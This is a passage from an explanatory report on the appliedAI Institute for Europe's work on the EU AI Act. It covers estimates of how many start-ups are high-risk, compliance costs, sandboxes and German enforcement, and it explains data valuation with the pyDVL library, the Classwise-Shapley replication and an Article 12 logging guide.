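The calculation is only an illustration, because a start-up's use cases are not independent. In the extreme case, where all of a start-up's use cases belong to the same class, about 25% of use cases could be high-risk, and the Commission's estimate would be too low for this group. The published figures are consistent with either assumption. The Institute could report much more, because its models labelled all 2,451 use cases, but it reports only the riskiest one for each start-up. Even a full count would cover only start-ups' products, not all the AI that companies use.

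The 25.4% also depends on leaving out the 69 unclassified start-ups. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 22.6% if none of those 69 is high-risk and 33.6% if all of them are. This range assumes the other 559 labels are correct.

A share of companies is the better figure for some purposes. For example, an authority that has to supervise and advise start-ups needs to know how many have high-risk products. A quarter is a reasonable first guess for companies like those on the list.

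### What compliance might cost

In the study, the Institute uses an estimate of compliance costs that Andrea Renda and colleagues made in 2021 for the Commission's impact assessment. They put the first-year cost of setting up and maintaining compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one product. The study contains no new data on these costs.

The median start-up on the list had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on its risk class. The estimated cost would take up between 9% and 22% of that.

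But the estimate predates the final Act, which lets small companies submit simpler technical documentation and pay lower fees. Many start-ups also have far fewer than 50 employees, and it is unclear how the cost changes with company size. Companies that already have procedures for complying with product law, such as medical device makers, should face a lighter burden.

The Institute also reports that funding does not yet reflect compliance costs. High-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €8.7 million for those with transparency obligations and €5.7 million for low-risk ones. These figures date from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, and include money invested years earlier, so they cannot show how investors respond to the Act. The Institute calls the finding purely descriptive.

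### Postponement, guidance and fines

The Institute recommended postponing both the high-risk and the transparency obligations, as the Commission had proposed in the Digital Omnibus, so that companies would have time to apply the technical standards and the code of practice on transparency. It also asked Germany to give its supervisory authorities enough legal and technical staff. It said the authorities should start with guidance, give companies credit for acting in good faith and treat fines as a last resort.

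On 7 May 2026, before the study came out, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk obligations, so the study cannot have influenced that decision. The case for postponement also does not depend on whether 5% or 25% of systems are high-risk, because companies would face the same delays either way. Standards and guidelines are late, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes delays in setting up authorities in many member states.

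A high count of high-risk systems can also be a reason not to postpone the Act's requirements. The more such systems there are, the more job applicants, borrowers and patients have to wait for the protection that the Act promises them. Postponement also puts companies that prepared for the original date at a disadvantage, because they have already paid for compliance and their competitors have not. The Institute does not weigh these drawbacks in the study.

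There is also little evidence that the Act has deterred founders. In its 2025 list, the appliedAI Institute for Europe saw no negative effect on the number of new AI start-ups. This is weak evidence, since companies usually join the list some time after they start, and the Institute cautions that it cannot establish cause and effect.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can test AI products whose legal status is uncertain. The original Act required every member state to have access to one by August 2026. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2025 policy brief *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, by Lajla Fetic, Demian Niemeyer and Till Klein, argues that the main purpose of sandboxes is for authorities and developers to learn from each other, and that governments misunderstand them when they treat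 them as a way to speed up compliance. The brief draws on interviews and on sandboxes in six places, including Norway, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

They would therefore admit to a sandbox only products that are new and useful and that raise a real legal question. Their example is Avisé Labs, a start-up whose AI gives early warnings about patients. It needs clinical data and real-world tests to find out how well the system works. But the requirements of medical device law and the AI Act are unclear or conflict, and supervisors have no established benchmarks. By this standard, the news agent among the 69 unclassified start-ups would not need a sandbox, because its maker already knows what it does.

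Inside the sandbox, the authority could offer three degrees of flexibility:

- non-binding guidance on specific questions about the product;
- a commitment not to impose certain penalties during the test, provided that the company meets agreed conditions;
- a temporary exemption from a legal duty, where a law allows such experiments.

The brief's proposal on publication may conflict with its aim of attracting small companies. Under the Act, the public can see a report on the test only if both the company and the authority agree. The Institute wants to make consent to publishing the key findings a condition of taking part, so that others can learn from each case. It also acknowledges that having to disclose trade secrets puts start-ups off. It proposes a standard report with a public part and a confidential part, which helps only if the useful lessons can be separated from the secrets.

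### Germany's implementing law

Each member state decides which authorities enforce the Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2024 study *AI regulation Made in Germany?* called for central supervisory bodies, stronger outside certifiers, sandboxes and a common approach to assessing effects on fundamental rights. In March 2026 Fetic, who heads the Institute's policy work, commented on the government's draft law for a Bundestag hearing.

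In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Fetic (2026) expected more than a hundred German authorities to share supervision under the AI Act, whereas Spain and Poland had each named one. She would have preferred one or a few, but this would probably have required a treaty between the federal states. Because the draft law built on existing authorities, she focused on getting them to interpret the Act consistently. She asked for more money and a stronger coordinating role for the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy. She also asked for a formal procedure to settle disagreements, and wanted the national sandbox to allow real testing as well as legal advice.

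Others share the concern about fragmentation. Monsees and Fuß write in *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) that success depends on whether coordination can prevent uneven enforcement across the states. The trade publication Euro Security warns in *AI Regulation* of 16 different interpretations, one for each state.

One of Fetic's proposals would benefit the Institute directly. She recommended that the government integrate and expand existing support services, and gave the Bavarian accelerator that the Institute leads as an example. She disclosed the Institute's role in a footnote. She also proposed evaluating the effectiveness of the Bundesnetzagentur's advice to companies and public bodies after 12 months instead of three years, using measures such as waiting times and the number of users.

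## Open-source software and compliance guidance

The Institute also publishes open-source software and an online guide for engineers who build AI systems. Its machine learning group, TransferLab, develops the software. The guide explains how to turn the AI Act's requirements into engineering work. The code repository for TransferLab's main library, pyDVL, dates from 2 April 2021, almost three weeks before the Commission proposed the Act, so the library was not made for it.

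### TransferLab

TransferLab looks for promising machine learning research, tests it and explains it to practitioners, according to the appliedAI Institute's recruitment page *ML Research engineer*. The lab publishes software, introductions to research topics and short summaries of papers. It has also run an open seminar with speakers from universities and companies, including Microsoft Research.

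There is little record of who founded the group. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that pyDVL's repository once belonged to an account named after the Initiative, so the work began before the Institute existed.

It is unclear how active TransferLab still is. In March 2026 the appliedAI Institute for Europe's website still listed the group's blog, but its *Seminar* page had no upcoming talks. Work on pyDVL has also slowed.

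### Data valuation and the Shapley value

Data valuation assigns each training example a number for how much it helps or harms a model. The *pyDVL* page on the Python Package Index (PyPI) suggests two uses for these numbers. High values show which examples matter most, and low values point to examples that may be mislabeled or not belong in the data.

The simplest method removes one example, retrains the model and measures how much its score drops. This works poorly on large datasets, because removing one example out of 10,000 usually changes almost nothing. It also undervalues examples that can replace each other, because the model still does well when only one of them is removed.

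The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids the second problem and reduces the first. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time and recording how much each one changes the model's score. The change depends on what the model has already seen, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

value of i = (1 / n!) × Σ [u(P ∪ {i}) − u(P)]

Here n is the number of examples, the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of examples that come before i in an order, and u is the score of a model trained on a given set. The model is scored on a "valuation set" of examples that it does not train on.

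Take three examples, A, B and C, where C has the wrong label. Suppose the model scores 0 with no data, 0.6 with A or B alone and 0.1 with C alone. It scores 0.7 with A and B, 0.5 with C and either of the others, and 0.6 with all three. The six orders give these changes:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
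| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.317** | **0.317** | **−0.033** |

The values add up to 0.6, the score with all the data. Only C has a negative value. It helps only when it comes first, because in this case even a bad example is better than none. Removing one example at a time would also have identified C as a bad example, but it would have given A and B only 0.1 each, although either alone is enough for a score of 0.6.

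### Sampling and influence functions

Computing exact Shapley values requires training and scoring a model on every subset of the data. The number of subsets doubles with every added example. Three examples have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 500 have more than 10¹⁵⁰.

pyDVL therefore estimates the values from a random sample of orders. For each order it adds the examples one by one and records the changes, and then it averages them. A common shortcut is to stop partway through an order once further examples barely change the score. With 500 examples and 500 orders, this still takes up to 250,000 rounds of training, so it suits small, fast models best.

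Influence functions, the library's other main tool, avoid the retraining. They estimate how the error on one particular test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. pyDVL computes approximately

influence = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train),

where ∇L is the gradient, which describes how the error on an example changes with each of the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive result means that the training example helps with that test example, and a negative one means that it harms. For a model with a million parameters H has a trillion entries, so pyDVL offers several ways to approximate the calculation. The method needs a model whose error changes smoothly with its parameters, such as a neural network. It does not work for decision trees.

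The developers demonstrated influence functions on images of blood cells in *Data valuation for machine learning*, a 2024 PyCon DE talk. Each cell was labeled as infected with malaria or healthy, and users of the dataset had suspected that some labels were wrong. The developers looked at the training images with the most harmful influence on test images. Some appeared to be mislabeled, while others were just confusing, such as a healthy cell with a ring that resembled a parasite.

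An audience member asked how the presenters avoid throwing out rare but correct examples. They answered that the software deletes nothing and that a person should inspect the suspicious examples. This is sensible advice, but it means the method only produces a list of examples to check.

### The Classwise-Shapley replication

The team's most thorough test of data valuation is *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation* (Semmler and de Benito Delgado, 2024), which used pyDVL to repeat experiments that Stephanie Schoch and colleagues had published in 2022. Markus Semmler worked at the Initiative and Miguel de Benito Delgado at the Institute.

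Schoch and colleagues had noticed that a mislabelled example can raise a model's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the class that the example belongs to. Their method, Classwise-Shapley, therefore replaces the usual score with

u = a × eᵇ,

where a counts correct predictions for the example's own class and b counts correct predictions for all other classes, both as a share of the whole valuation set. If a is close to zero, the score stays low however well the model does on the other classes.

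The replication used the original nine datasets, five of tabular data and four of images, and ran each experiment 20 times. Most of the training sets had 500 examples. Semmler and de Benito Delgado also added two methods that the original study had not compared. One, Data Banzhaf, gives every subset equal weight instead of averaging over orders. In the example above, A and B would each score 0.3 and C would score −0.05.

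The first test removed the most valuable examples and measured how fast accuracy fell. A faster fall means the method was better at finding the examples that matter. Data Banzhaf beat Classwise-Shapley on eight of the nine datasets, with far less computation. The exception was a dataset with seven classes of very uneven size.

The second test measured whether deliberately mislabelled examples, which made up 20% of the training data, received the lowest values. Data Banzhaf did poorly. The paper recommends Classwise-Shapley for this task, but in the paper's detailed results, an older Shapley method that stops early in each ordering of the training examples did as well or better on most datasets. Classwise-Shapley clearly won only on two datasets with very uneven class sizes.

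Two other results matter more in practice. To save computation, engineers would like to compute values with a simple model and use them for a more complex one, but this gave mixed results. When Semmler and de Benito Delgado transferred values from logistic regression to a model based on decision trees, every method failed on five of the nine datasets. The rankings were also unstable, and with two of the Shapley methods, no example stayed among the most valuable in all 20 runs. The model itself involved no randomness, so the instability came from the methods sampling too few orders or subsets.

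Semmler and de Benito Delgado conclude that these methods are far from automatic and suit careful users willing to look at their data. Their judgment is credible because, as the library's developers, they have little reason to understate how well its methods work.

### Releases and use

pyDVL is free under the LGPL, a licence that lets companies use it in commercial products. It offers about a dozen valuation methods and works with most models that follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. Its influence functions require PyTorch, a framework for neural networks.

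The team published 14 versions between October 2022 and May 2024, but only one since. Version 0.10.0, which the appliedAI Institute's *pyDVL* (2025) dates to 10 April 2025, was still the latest on 1 December 2026. *aai-institute/pyDVL*, a project listing from late 2025, dates the most recent code change to 7 September 2025. At that point, 73 issues were open.

Few people seem to use the library. Ecosyste.ms counted 126 monthly downloads of pydvl in mid-2025 and found no other packages that depend on it. The monthly count was 441 in May 2024, but the team had just released three versions in four weeks, which tends to raise downloads. Download counts are only a rough guide because they miss some users and include automated downloads.

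### From Article 12 to a database

As part of the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, the appliedAI Institute produced a free website that guides engineers through the AI Act. It describes the requirements for high-risk systems, links them to engineering practices and provides working code for a fictional example. Unlike the Risk Classification Database, it mainly helps companies that already know their system is high-risk.

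The example in the appliedAI Institute's *AI-Powered HR Assistant* is a program that screens job applicants. It predicts whether an applicant's current income fits the job's salary range, on the assumption that people who earn much more or less are a poor match. The Institute warns that this assumption is too simple and could be unfair, and that nobody should use the program for real hiring.

The guide shows how to implement legal requirements such as record-keeping in code. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation.

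The law does not list the data that most systems must record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* page therefore proposes a procedure:

1. Define the system's purpose, its conditions of use and any changes already planned.
2. Identify situations that could create a risk or substantially modify the system.
3. Set the conditions for detecting those situations.
4. Decide which events to log for each risk, how often and in what format.
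5. Build the log, and decide who can read it and who receives reports.

The main engineering step is to keep an "inference log", a permanent record of every prediction. The institute's *Inference Log* says the log should contain enough information to reconstruct how the system reached a result. The institute's *Inference Logging* gives a design with four database tables, for requests, responses, errors and additional information. Software between the application and the model records each request automatically, so programmers cannot forget to do it.

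If an applicant complains in March about a rejection in January, the employer can look up the data the program received, its prediction and the model version. The appliedAI Institute's *System Components* explains that the log in the example system also stores how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. A tool uses the same records to warn when applicants start to differ from the training data or the model's performance drops.

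### What the guide cannot settle

A company can follow all these steps and still not know whether its log is sufficient. It decides which events are relevant based on its own risk assessment, and a supervisory authority may disagree. A European standard on logging is supposed to give more concrete instructions, but it was still a draft when the Institute wrote the page. The guide states that following it does not guarantee compliance.

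*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear responsibilities or poor oversight. In the hiring example, such a log would show that the program rejected an applicant, but not whether a recruiter checked the decision.

The guide already partly addresses this objection by recommending that providers record what users do and change, but its four-table design has no dedicated place for this information. The law does not clearly support the paper's position either, because Article 12 explicitly requires records of the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Recording the recruiter's decision would still be wise, because it takes little effort and could be important evidence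 in a dispute.

Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, and the guide recommends keeping them for the longer period where another law also requires records. But EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data, and a log of job applications contains a lot of it. The guide recommends encrypting the logs and restricting access to them, but a company still has to set its own deletion date.

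### Does pyDVL help with data governance?

The Act's rules on data cover more than finding bad examples. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system will operate, and the provider must deal with the data's origin and possible biases and gaps.

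pyDVL can help most with errors. The appliedAI Institute's *Data quality* page recommends simple checks for missing fields, duplicates and impossible values such as a negative age. These checks cannot find a wrong label that looks plausible, but data valuation sometimes can. It could also help to investigate bias. If the valuation set contains only applicants over 50, for example, low values show which training examples make the model worse for that group.

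pyDVL is much less useful for the other requirements. It only rates examples already in the data, so it cannot find missing groups. It also measures usefulness against the valuation set, and the appliedAI Institute warns in its own review of the field that errors in this set distort the values. The Institute also says there is no automatic way to decide how many low-value examples to remove. If a group is missing from the valuation set, correct examples of that group may look useless, and deleting them would make the data less representative.

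The guide's hiring program, for example, is trained on US census data, so a real version for European employers would probably fail the requirement that data suit the place of use. pyDVL would not detect this problem if the valuation set came from the same census. The library can therefore help with one part of the data governance duty, but a provider that relied on it alone would not comply.

Parts of the guide also need checking against the current law. The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance* page quotes a sentence from Article 10 that refers to paragraphs 2 to 5. The Digital Omnibus has since deleted paragraph 5 and changed that sentence.

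### Courses, standards and the AI Pact

The Institute teaches the same material in a course, *AI Act Engineering*, which is part of the Bavarian accelerator. Participants learn which requirements they can meet with existing open-source tools and where standards are still missing. The trainers are Akhil Deo, a co-author of the 2026 start-up study, and Kristof Schröder, who appears to be one of pyDVL's main developers. The course description lists no price.

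There is less evidence of the Institute's work on standards. appliedAI's *Trustworthy AI* lists Till Klein as a member of the OECD's network of AI experts, a role in international policy rather than in writing technical standards. In a white paper on the Initiative's website, appliedAI (2025) reports that it discussed AI governance and the state of standardisation with corporate partners during 2024. Neither document shows that the Institute helped to draft a standard or joined the AI Pact, the Commission's scheme for companies that pledge to apply parts of the Act early.
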